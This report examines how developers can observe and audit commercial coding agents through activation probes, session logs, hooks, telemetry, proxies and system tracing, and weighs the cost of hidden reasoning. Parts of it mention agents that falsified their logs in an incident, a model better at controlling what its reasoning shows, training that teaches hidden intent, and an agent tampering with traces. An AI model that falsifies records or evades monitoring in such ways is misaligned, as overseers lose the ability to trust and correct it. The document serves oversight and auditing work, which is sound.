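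These tools matter more if reasoning text reveals less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of its tested models at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Three routes to a model's activations

Developers who use Claude Code or Codex with the vendor's own models can't apply any of these methods to their sessions. They could get at least some of the information in three ways.

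| Route | Available today | What a developer could learn | What may not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model in the same harness | Yes | How that model responds internally to the harness and task | The probe, its features and its error rates |
| Vendor-run readouts through an API | Apparently not | A score for each step of the developer's own session | The meaning of a score after a model update |
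| Supervised access for outside evaluators | Yes for transcripts and model versions; for activations, in joint research | Independently checked findings about one model version | The findings, to later models or other harnesses |

Some harnesses accept other companies' models, as Sung showed by running Claude Code with GLM 4.7, an open-weight model. A developer who hosts such a model could record its activations and test, for instance, whether a reminder from the harness activates a signal associated with being tested. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability research, offers trained NLAs that anyone can try and code for training new ones.

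The results would describe GLM 4.7, not Claude. A probe's weights apply to positions in one model's activation vectors, and the same position in another model can represent something else or not exist. The method and labelled tasks are easier to reuse than the probe itself. Jiang and colleagues trained new detectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again found that labelling attempts worked better than labelling only successes. But *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* found that the timing of the signals differed from model to model.

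Even a single model can require different probes at different effort levels. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tries to predict, before a model starts to write, whether it will succeed. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76. The model's activations still partly encoded whether it would succeed, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't fully extract.

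Results from weaker open models may also be better than a vendor would get on its strongest model. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict from the visible record of a run when the model was more capable. They did not test whether capability caused the difference.

A developer could also give a commercial agent's log to an open-weight model and probe that model's activations, as in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. This might help locate a fault, but it would measure how the open-weight model represents the log, not what Claude or GPT computed while writing it.

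**Vendor-run readouts.** A vendor could run a probe on its server and return only the result. For example, call 9 in the login session might come with a test-tampering score of 0.03. The developer would learn something about the actual session without receiving the weights or activations, which would limit the risk of distillation. *HackTrace* measured a small overhead, which suggests that this is feasible, although the figure excludes the work of adding a probe to a system that serves many customers at once. Kramár and colleagues (2026) published work on production-ready probes for Google's Gemini models, and Jiang and colleagues adapted part of their method.

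To interpret a score, the developer would need to know what the vendor had labelled as tampering, how often the probe raised false alarms on similar projects, and which versions of the model and probe produced it. If a model update changed the activations, an old threshold could give more or fewer alarms even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The developer would also have to trust the vendor's calculation.

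Supervised access lets outside evaluators check a vendor's claims without the vendor publishing the model. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this can work for reasoning text, but the investigators couldn't rerun the restricted model to test what had caused its actions. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of a model with and without its training to avoid harm, so they can compare behaviour even if they don't see the model's activations.

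Work on activations has so far involved the vendor's own researchers. In *Activation Oracles*, three authors ran all the Claude Haiku experiments, and they are also lead authors of Anthropic's NLA paper. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore include a commercial model without everyone on the team working with it directly. An independent evaluator would need a fixed copy of the model, permission to run interventions as well as read activations, and freedom to publish results that the vendor dislikes. To draw conclusions about a product such as Claude Code, the evaluator would also have to run the model in the same harness and with the same settings as the product's users.

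## How developers can record and test an agent themselves

Developers can record what a commercial agent does on their own machine and test it again after an update, although they can't read the model's activations or full reasoning text. The table lists five ways of recording, from the easiest to the least dependent on the vendor's software. It shows what each would record when the agent ran `test_login.py` in call 11 of the login session.

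| Method | Record of call 11 | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | The command and its output | The vendor, in any release |
| Hook | The command, its result and anything else the developer's script saves | The vendor or the developer's employer |
| Telemetry export, default settings | The tool's name, success, duration and data sizes | The vendor or the developer's employer |
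| Proxy | The call as the harness received it, and the result it sent back | The vendor, by changing the harness or encrypting more of the traffic |
| Operating-system tracing | The programs the test started and the files it opened | The developer, on a machine they control |

### Session logs

Session logs need no setup. A developer can extend the 30-day limit on how long Claude Code keeps them, but an employer's settings can override this, so copying the logs elsewhere is safer. The copy should include the scratchpad, a temporary directory where the agent may keep helper scripts and intermediate results. According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes this directory along with the log, and the operating system may clear it sooner, for example on a restart.

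Claude Code has a setting that stops it from writing logs, so a missing log doesn't prove that no session took place. Codex also keeps a local history file if the user has enabled it, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

### Hooks

A hook is a command, supplied by the developer, that the harness runs at a set point in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* states that Claude Code can run one before and after every tool call, except a call that ends the conversation. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments, the call's identifier, the working directory and usually the effort level. Tool calls by subagents trigger the same hooks. Successful and failed calls trigger different events, so a developer who sets up a hook only for successes could miss failed test runs.

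A hook can also save information that the session log lacks. For example, it could save a fingerprint of the project's files whenever the agent runs a test. In the reordered login session, where the agent edited `client.py` after testing, the fingerprints would show that the tests had passed on an earlier version of the code.

Hooks on tool calls don't receive the model's name. A hook at the start of a session may receive it, and another kind of hook reports later changes of model. If a hook script crashes, the tool call normally goes ahead and the record has a gap, but the developer can make a crash block the call.

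Administrators can restrict hooks to those the company has approved. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic announced that hooks for completed calls would also run when a new message had interrupted the turn. After that update, a record made with hooks could contain more calls even if the agent behaved the same. Codex also has hooks, but it loads a project's own hooks only if the user has marked the project as trusted.

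### Telemetry export

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending measurements from running software to a collector that the developer chooses. Claude Code and Codex both support it, with export off by default. This export is separate from the vendors' own telemetry.

Claude Code can export the model's name, effort level, token counts, duration and a request identifier for each request to the model. These records would have filled a gap in Vanik's published analysis, which didn't list the settings for each session.

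Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes settings that add content to the export:

| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The developer's prompts, and the agent's replies unless another setting excludes them |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands and other tool arguments |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Inputs and outputs of certain tools; requires tracing, a beta feature |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Whole requests and responses, without the reasoning |

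Some of this content is incomplete. Claude Code shortens tool arguments longer than 512 characters, so a large edit would be cut off. The tool-content setting records nothing for a tool call that ends in an error, although the tool-details setting can capture the error message. The last setting can save complete requests and responses to disk, but Anthropic removes the reasoning from these too.

Changes to the telemetry can look like changes in the agent. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code attributed too many requests to outside tools, so this measure drops after an upgrade. Anthropic can also remove a measure. Claude Code sent a separate event for its safety checks in versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311, but stopped in version 2.1.312. Developers can still see refused tool calls in another event, though not always which check refused them.

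Codex's export covers similar ground. It includes the model, reasoning settings, approval decisions and a snippet of each tool's output.

### A proxy for API traffic

A proxy relays requests between the harness and the vendor's server and can save a copy of each. Developers can direct Claude Code to a proxy with the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` variable, and Codex with the `openai_base_url` setting. The saved traffic includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the requests the harness makes outside the main conversation.

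The recording also includes the name of the requested model. In Sung's capture, Claude Code requested a cheaper model for conversation titles and for a subagent that explored the code, and a more capable one for the main agent. Sung used GLM 4.7 for all of these requests, so he could also read the model's reasoning. With the vendors' own models, a proxy can't decrypt the full reasoning or Codex's instructions to subagents.

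Using a proxy can change the agent's behaviour. Claude Code's auto mode approves some actions without asking the user, and Anthropic's server can check the actions. Since 6 November 2026, if a session runs through an intermediary such as a proxy, Claude Code may ask about or deny actions that the server can't check, unless the developer selects the older built-in check. A developer comparing two versions of an agent should therefore use the proxy for both or for neither.

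### Operating-system tracing

An operating system can record what every program does, including the harness. On Linux, for example, `strace` logs each time a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network address. If the agent runs a script that deletes 50 files, the session log contains the command that ran the script, while the `strace` output contains all 50 deletions.

Tracing can also help expose false logs like those some agents produced in the Hugging Face incident. An agent with enough permissions could interfere with a trace too, so it is safer to run the agent in a virtual machine and record from outside.

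A system trace doesn't show what the model received. A search for "session expired" might open every file in the project, but the model would get only the matching lines. The trace also mixes the harness's own activity with the agent's, and it shows that an encrypted connection was made but not its contents. Vendors can't turn off tracing on the developer's machine, but tracing a cloud session that runs on the vendor's machine requires the vendor's permission.

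### Reading and sharing traces

Raw logs are hard to read, so developers have built viewers for them. Willison (2025) uses a small tool that converts Claude Code's logs into formatted text. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes another viewer, claude-devtools. Its creator wrote it after a Claude Code update started showing on screen only how many files the agent had read, instead of listing them. Anthropic had moved the list to a detailed view that some users found too cluttered. The tool reads the session logs as Claude Code writes them and shows each edit, the token use and the work of subagents.

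Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is intended for large collections of traces. A user describes a behaviour, such as "the agent weakened a test", and language models search the traces for examples. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a language model can misjudge a trace, so a person still needs to check a sample of the results.

Agent Trace, a specification that Cursor published in early 2026, links ranges of lines in a file to the model and conversation that produced them. A record in this format could show that a model wrote the new lines in `client.py`, but not whether the agent tested them. OpenTelemetry has shared field names for generative AI. Claude Code uses some of them, which makes its data easier to analyse alongside data from another harness.

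Secrets and private code limit how much of a trace a developer can share. Permission rules can stop the agent from reading known password files, and automatic scanners can find many passwords and keys in existing logs. But a scanner can't determine whether a company considers an algorithm confidential, and even a file name may reveal an unannounced product. Keeping logs longer also increases the harm if someone gains access to them.

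The default telemetry export is safer to share because it omits prompts, commands and file contents, although it can still identify the user. Developers can roughly count reads per edit from tool names alone, though the count would miss files that the agent reads with shell commands.

### Preparing a fair comparison

A developer who wants to know whether an update has made an agent worse should first hold constant everything that isn't being tested, including the model, harness version, effort setting, permissions and project instructions. Saving a model choice may not keep the model constant. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Claude Code moved Pro and Max subscribers who had saved Fable 5.1 to the new default. The developer should therefore request the exact model for every run and record which one the harness reports.

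Small harness changes can affect behavioural measures. Before the 3 November release, Claude Code could return a note that nothing had changed when an agent reread an unchanged file. It now returns the file's contents. The release also changed how Claude Code chooses the effort level for subagents that run on a different model from the main agent.

Claude Code's behaviour can still change when the version number is fixed, because it also fetches feature flags, which are settings on Anthropic's server that turn features on or off. Since 6 November, developers have been able to block these flags and use the built-in defaults. Doing so makes runs easier to compare, but the developer then tests a configuration that most users don't have.

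A project's own history is a good source of tasks. The developer can restore the code to its state before a known bug fix, remove the later history so that the agent can't find the answer, and check the result with tests that the agent never saw. Parikh uses a similar design, in which each small project has a correct solution, a shortcut that only looks finished, and a hidden check. He warns that fixed public tasks can end up in a model's training data, so a long-running test also needs new tasks.

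The developer should also compare the old version with itself, as in Badertdinov and Golubev's split-half control, to see how much results vary by chance. Alternating runs of the old and new versions helps keep server conditions similar for both.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the change. If every run is independent, the following formula gives the approximate number needed for each version:

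runs per version = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the old and new solve rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.960, and the test gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842, and the test detects a real change of the assumed size 80% of the time.

For a fall from 60% to 57%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2451) ÷ 0.03², or about 4,230 runs per version. Larger falls require far fewer:

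| Solve rate falls from 60% to | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 57% | About 4,230 |
| 55% | About 1,530 |
| 50% | About 385 |
| 40% | About 95 |

The 3-point comparison would take about 8,460 runs in total. Parikh's metered runs cost about two dollars per configuration, or 11 cents per run. At that price the test would cost around $940, but his tasks are small, and a realistic repair would usually cost more.

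Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number, because differences in difficulty between tasks no longer add noise. For one run per version on each task, the formula becomes:

tasks = (z₁ + z₂)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, d is the share of tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If d is 20%, detecting a 3-point fall requires about 1,740 tasks. If the two results on each task were unrelated, d would be 48.6% and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed. Developers can estimate d before the update arrives by running the current version twice on the same tasks.

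Few developers have 1,740 suitable tasks. A developer without that many could run 174 tasks ten times with each version and get similar precision, but the result would apply only to those tasks.

Behavioural measures can change much more than the solve rate. In Badertdinov and Golubev's test of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent inspected its changes after its last write in 66.8% of runs at xHigh effort and 24.1% at medium. With these rates, the first formula gives about 18 runs per version, though it is only a rough guide for so few runs.

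A change in behaviour doesn't by itself mean lower quality, so a developer could use a behavioural measure as an early warning and then run a larger test of the solve rate. Choosing the measure in advance reduces false alarms.

### Public trackers

Marginlab's tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, and publishes the solve rate. If the baseline were known exactly, the smallest statistically significant change would be about 13.8 points for one day of results and about 2.5 points for 30 days pooled. But pooling would hide a short-lived fault. Anthropic's brevity instruction, for example, was in place for only four days. The tracker would have run about 200 tasks in that time, enough to detect a change of roughly 7 points but not one of 3.

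Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% level has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent.

In a Hacker News discussion of Marginlab's results in late January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team wrote that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. This confirms the fault, but not that the tracker detected it, because two days of testing produce only about 100 runs.

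Parikh's tests are designed to run on every release rather than every day. They could reveal a change in how an agent reports its work, which a solve rate doesn't measure, but three runs per scenario are too few to detect a small change.

### Locating the cause of a change

A developer who keeps an old copy of the harness can narrow down the cause of a decline in performance, as long as the vendor's server still accepts that version. If the new harness does worse than the old one on the same day with the same model, the cause is probably the harness or the prompts it sends. If the old harness does worse than it did a month earlier with the same tasks and settings, the cause is more likely on the server side.

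If something changed on the server, the test can't show whether it was the model, the software that runs it or a hidden part of the prompt. Parikh points out that providers update models and serving settings without notice, so even a repeat test of an old model measures that model as the provider currently runs it.

Developers also rely on the vendor to tell them which model answered. Claude Code's telemetry can record when the API retried a refused request on another model, but developers can't use this to independently verify which model produced a response. A fingerprinting method such as LIDAR could provide some evidence, but it would be least reliable at detecting a small update that left the model's usual behaviour unchanged.

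None of these methods recovers the hidden reasoning. If an agent starts editing files without reading them first, a developer can tell when the change began and measure its size, but can't tell whether the model is reasoning less or reasoning as much as before and reaching different conclusions.

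## What opacity costs developers and what openness costs vendors

In early 2026, version 2.1.20 of Claude Code stopped displaying the names of the files the agent read. In the login session, earlier versions would have listed `test_login.py`, `session.py` and `token.py` as the agent opened them. The new version would have shown a line such as "Read 3 files". The session log still recorded the names, but a developer watching the agent could no longer see at a glance which files it was reading.

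Cherny explained the change on Hacker News. He wrote that when Anthropic launched Claude Code, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or even days. Runs that long fill a terminal with output, and a terminal has one font size and sometimes draws text slowly. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display for over a month before its release. Cherny reported that most users preferred it but conceded that it had "missed the mark" for some.

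One of those was a chief technology officer working on a large codebase, where files containing the word "payment" can belong to unrelated parts of the business. He wanted to see the file names for the first few seconds to check that Claude was looking in the right place before he turned to something else. Another user had often seen what Claude was reading and interrupted it to add missing context, which he or she believed had saved thousands of tokens.

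The most serious objection came from a developer who uses a screen reader, software that speaks text aloud in order. He had been able to use the short list of file names. Once it was gone, he had to choose between too little information and far too much, because he couldn't skim a longer display.

Anthropic changed the existing "verbose mode" to show file names rather than adding a separate setting for them, and moved reasoning, subagent output and other detail behind a keyboard shortcut. Cherny also promised shorter subagent output in the next release. Many users kept rejecting verbose mode because they remembered it showing too much text, and Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it.

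Some users doubted the technical reason, since terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades. Even if they are right, a long list of files can be hard to read. But Cherny never explained what a developer could do with just the number of files. When asked, he said only that the display had to strike a balance.

### Steering and debugging

A developer who notices a wrong assumption early can stop the agent before it builds on the mistake. File names are enough to catch some wrong assumptions, but others require the reasoning text. One user in the discussion often saw Claude write that it needed to look into several things and then not do so. While the reasoning was visible to him, he could interrupt and make Claude follow its own plan.

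Turning on reasoning also moves some of the agent's commentary out of the visible output. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts what agents write and do into activities such as retrieving, interpreting and verifying. Interpretation of tool results had its largest share of the visible output when reasoning was off, and much less of it remained there when reasoning was on. A developer who turns reasoning on to get a better repair may therefore no longer see remarks such as "tokens expire after an hour and nothing refreshes them".

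Vendors can reply that developers rarely need the raw text to steer an agent. A progress update or a summary can contain that same remark in one sentence and is quicker to read. This is a good reply for a developer watching a session with summaries switched on.

A summary works less well for debugging afterwards, because the developer may need a detail that the summariser dropped and cannot recover it. Where Codex encrypts the main agent's instructions to a subagent, the developer doesn't get even a summary of them.

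### Paying for hidden reasoning

Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens a model writes, whether the developer sees a summary or nothing. The summary itself is free, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. In September 2026, output from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million tokens. Suppose the model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning before a call and the developer gets a 200-token summary:

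- cost of the reasoning: 8,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.16
- cost of 200 tokens at the same price: 200 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.004

The text the developer can read would account for one-fortieth of the charge. If the model reasoned this much before each of the 12 calls in the login session, the reasoning would cost $1.92. On most recent Claude models, earlier reasoning also stays in the conversation, and Anthropic bills it again as input.

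Customers can now see how much of the output they are charged for is reasoning. Each response from Anthropic includes a `thinking_tokens` field, which counts the raw reasoning and not the summary. In the company's example, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are reasoning. The cost shown by Claude Code's software development kit is less reliable. Anthropic warns that the kit estimates it on the developer's machine from a stored price list, which can be out of date.

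An itemised count of reasoning tokens arrives too late to help developers plan their spending. *Token Budgets* (2026) puts hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the volume of the visible output. Software that sets money aside before each request can't know how much reasoning the request will use, and on reasoning-heavy work it reserved 12 to 40 times what was needed. A developer can cap a single request's output, including reasoning, but the cap applies separately to each request in the agent loop, so it doesn't limit the cost of the whole repair.

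The best defence of these charges is that customers are buying results. A developer can compare what two models cost per solved task without reading either model's reasoning, and the one that reasons more may be cheaper. This answers the complaint about value, but it doesn't help a customer who wonders whether the model really produced 8,000 tokens.

### Auditing hidden token counts

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise a bill without necessarily improving the answer. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect it without showing the customer the model's reasoning.

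In *CoIn* (2025), the vendor commits to a set of fingerprints of the reasoning, and an outside auditor checks how much text there is and whether it is relevant to the answer. This method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) needs less cooperation from the vendor on each request. A model estimates from the prompt and the answer how long the reasoning should have been, and the auditor looks for bills that are far from that estimate.

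Both methods are much weaker against a vendor that sets out to defeat them. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, simulated such a vendor. In the setting most favourable to the vendor, it could overstate hidden tokens by 1,469% on average without detection, which would turn an honest $100 bill into about $1,569. Under a statistical audit for services that show their full reasoning, the vendor could still overstate the count by about 51%, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

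These experiments show that publishing the reasoning wouldn't settle whether vendors bill correctly, but the experiments are no evidence that any real vendor overcharges. In all three audits, the vendor being audited supplies the evidence, so Hoque and colleagues want evidence that the vendor doesn't control, such as a record from secure hardware or a rerun by a third party.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system that ties each charge to the user's signed authorisation and a signed receipt from the provider. It adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request, and its auditor rejected all 1,600 attack attempts in a test. The system would expose a bill that didn't match its receipts, but its guarantee depends on the evidence being genuine, and the provider issues the receipts.

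Token counts can sometimes reveal hidden text as well as hidden charges. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of prompt tokens a provider reports with the number the auditor calculates from the messages sent. Nine of the 84 services the auditors could check this way reported a constant surplus, which suggests the provider had added a system prompt of its own. The auditor needs the model's tokenizer and prompt format, so the method suits open-weight models best.

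### Security review

A security reviewer mainly wants to know which files an agent read, which commands it ran and what it sent elsewhere. The tool-call record shows most of this, and vendors generally leave it with the developer. The shorter display can delay the discovery of a problem. If one of the three files the agent read had contained passwords, a person watching the screen would have had to open the details to notice.

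Reasoning text is valuable when a reviewer suspects that the record is false or wants to know why an agent took an action. In the Hugging Face incident, the investigators used it to find agents that had made their logs misleading.

Reasoning text can also be a security problem. An agent may repeat a password or a customer's data in its reasoning, and every stored copy is another place they could leak from. This is a weak reason to hide reasoning from the developer's own company, since Claude Code already copies file contents into a plain-text log. It is a stronger reason to leave reasoning out of transcripts shared outside the company.

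Hoque and colleagues suggest that visible reasoning would also make it easier to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse in that passage.

### Reproducible research

Hidden reasoning leaves researchers with results they can't fully examine. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested a commercial model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three kinds of prompt. The model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 billed tokens for hidden reasoning, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 for its visible assessment. The reasoning summary was empty in 50% of cases with one prompt, 20% with another and 7% with the third. The researchers therefore scored only the visible assessment. A second team could repeat the prompts but couldn't check whether the model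 had used the same reasoning to reach the same conclusion.

Researchers who want to study reasoning in general can use open-weight models, as Young did in his hint experiments. This is a reasonable answer to many academic complaints, but findings about those models may not explain why Claude Code or Codex made a particular edit.

Access to the full text of a model's reasoning wouldn't make commercial models easy to study, because vendors retire models and researchers also need to know the configuration. A vendor could disclose the configuration without exposing any reasoning.

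### Relying on the vendor after a fault

Users had to rely on Anthropic to explain the faults of spring 2026, although the company had an interest in the answer. Nothing suggests that its account was dishonest, and it admitted embarrassing mistakes, but customers who doubted the account had no way to check it.

With the full reasoning text, Vanik could have measured its length directly instead of estimating it from encrypted signatures, and could have looked for turns where the model no longer reasoned about a file before editing it. He still couldn't have learned from his own logs how many other customers were affected, or whether a change was deliberate.

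The `thinking_tokens` field now provides part of this information without showing the reasoning text. A developer who saves it with every response can plot how much a model reasons from week to week, and a drop of two-thirds would be obvious. The vendor supplies the number, and a drop might be harmless if the model has learned to reach good answers with less reasoning. Even so, the drop would give the developer a precise question to ask the vendor.

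### The reasons vendors give

Anthropic openly cites speed, which justifies leaving the field empty by default but doesn't explain why a developer who is willing to wait can't have the full text. Anthropic also says that producing a summary adds minimal delay. Cherny's argument about noise likewise justifies only a short display, with the rest one keypress away.

If any customer could request an agent's reasoning text, a rival could use it to train its own model, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says preventing this is the main purpose of the checks that bind reasoning to one conversation. Hoque and colleagues give the same explanation for hidden reasoning in general, and The Decoder suggests it is also why Codex encrypts its subagents' instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but they are outsiders' readings of the vendors' motives.

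Vendors' stated privacy concerns are narrower than the ones outsiders attribute to them. Anthropic mentions leaked transcripts, and OpenAI's advice for gpt-oss is about what an application's end users might see. Neither concern is a reason to keep developers from reading the reasoning of an agent that works on their own code.

The remaining reason for keeping the raw text private is that customers who saw it would complain whenever a passage looked rude, confused or alarming, and the vendor might be tempted to train such passages away. OpenAI's experiment showed that penalising revealing passages in training can teach a model to hide its intent. But the argument also relies on a prediction about how vendors would respond to complaints, and a vendor could publish the text and commit not to train on the reactions.

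One participant in the file-name discussion guessed at a worse motive, that Anthropic wanted to find out which users would notice a cheaper, weaker model. Another replied that a member of the Claude Code team had firmly denied this, and that a product updated on most working days would be unstable anyway. Neither offered evidence of Anthropic's motives.

### Whether hiding prevents distillation

Hiding reasoning is only a partial barrier. Before Anthropic tightened its checks, encrypted blocks could be reused across accounts. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) is about extracting hidden reasoning from frontier models, and it cites other 2026 papers on recovering such reasoning or copying a model's abilities without it.

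A rival can also learn from the parts of a trace that remain visible. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned some of Claude 3.7's behaviours from its traces, but Oderinwale's comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning text was necessary for this, or whether SWE-agent-LM-32B became as capable as Claude 3.7.

A vendor benefits from withholding a model's reasoning even if doing so only makes copying slower or more expensive. To measure that benefit, researchers could train one model on a stronger model's full reasoning, a second on summaries, and a third on actions and answers alone. If the third did nearly as well as the first, developers would be giving up a good deal of information for little protection. If it did much worse, Anthropic's case for withholding the raw text would be far stronger. The extraction papers test whether a determined person can get some of the text out, not how much withholding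 it hinders copying.

### How people watch agents

How much developers lose when part of an agent's trace is withheld depends on whether they read it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was "looking at the wrong folder". But the participants mostly found the traces illegible, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

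The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main conversation. It lists decisions the agent has made without being asked, suggests directions to explore, and answers questions about the run. Sixteen people tried it. Half built web applications with Google's coding agent Antigravity, and half made short videos. Each worked on one task with the panel and one without.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
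|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Felt involved in the agent's work (median, out of 7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median, out of 7) | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised what kind of game the agent was building in time to step in. Without Sidecar, he had understood what the agent was doing only when he saw the finished interface.

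The drawback was extra effort. Some participants felt pushed to think about the next step before they had dealt with the last one, and many looked at the panel more than at the code. A designer with no coding background had no use for questions about an algorithm, but would have liked to know why the agent had picked a certain font. The study lasted one session per person, and it measured ratings, behaviour and opinions, not whether the finished applications were better.

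Presentation also matters for people who read a trace afterwards. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) gave 20 users of coding agents ten traces from real sessions, either as the open-source agent OpenCode displays them or in a redesigned form with the same underlying record. The redesign's own developers report that it helped people understand the traces and locate errors better and faster. That people don't read traces may therefore be more a reason to improve the display than to withhold the contents.

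### Choices that the trace doesn't mention

Even a complete trace shows only what the agent did. In the login session, the agent could have made the test pass by raising the one-hour limit in `auth_config.toml`. It refreshed the token instead, which was probably right, but a developer reading its report wouldn't know there had been a choice. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), one user of research agents described silent choices as "forks in the road", and all 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why.

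*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) tested how people respond to seeing alternative analyses of the same question. The researchers gave 48 people with some knowledge of statistics two questions each, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Experts had already prepared several defensible analyses of each question, with conflicting results. Each participant saw a single analysis with an extreme result for one question, and three or nine analyses side by side for the other. The researchers told participants that AI had generated all the analyses.

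Participants gave their own estimate before and after. The researchers measured how far they had moved towards the extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

If someone starts at 0, sees a result of 2 and settles on 1.5, the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

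The weight was an estimated 0.28 lower when participants saw several analyses, and the probability that showing alternatives reduced it was 99.9%. Participants also spent 138 seconds longer on the results and found the task harder. Seeing nine analyses instead of three brought little clear benefit. On their own, participants rarely thought of an alternative analysis.

The single analysis was extreme by design, so the effect would probably be smaller with a typical one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also dropped outlying values that their registered plan would have kept. They studied data analysis, where alternatives produce numbers that people can compare at a glance. A coding agent would have to build several versions of a repair or describe the ones it rejected, and they tested neither approach.

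The result is still relevant to the dispute over raw reasoning, because people deferred less when someone had laid out the alternatives for them, and the full reasoning text wouldn't necessarily do that. It may omit options the agent didn't consider, and any it does mention may be hard to find among thousands of tokens. A short list of decisions that the developer hadn't specified could be more useful, and it would give a rival much less to train on.

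### Options between hiding and publishing

Vendors already use several intermediate forms of disclosure. Each meets some of the arguments above and leaves others untouched.

| Option | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts without text | Understanding a bill; noticing that a model reasons less than before | Whether the count is right; what the reasoning was about |
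| Change notices | Dating a change in behaviour; describing a research set-up | Faults the vendor hasn't noticed |
| Optional detail, such as file names, summaries and progress updates | Steering; live security checks; debugging | What a summary omits; reproducible study of the full reasoning |
| Raw access for vetted auditors | Checking a vendor's account of a fault; investigating serious incidents | Day-to-day steering; research by people without access |

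Vendors can easily provide token counts, which they already need for billing, and notices also take little effort. Users who read such notices would have learned about all the deliberate changes in spring 2026, but one developer had missed the dialog about lower effort. A notice that also appeared in the session log, next to the first session the change affected, would be harder to miss and easier to find later. Anthropic couldn't have announced the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because it didn't know the bug existed.

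Choosing the levels is the hard part of offering optional detail. The screen-reader user needed a few specific words per action, and a single switch between "short" and "long" can't give everyone the detail they need. Several people in the file-name discussion asked for separate settings for reasoning, file access, commands and subagents. Cherny called a similar proposal "a cool idea". More settings mean more combinations for Anthropic to test, but they don't expose anything new to a rival, because the file names and commands are already on the developer's machine.

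Of these options, only auditing lets an outsider read the raw reasoning while keeping it from competitors. Precedents include METR's investigation at OpenAI and the full reasoning text that Anthropic offered some Claude 4 customers "in rare cases". An auditor settling a dispute about billing or a suspected server fault would need more access than METR's investigators had, including the right to rerun requests and choose which sessions to examine.
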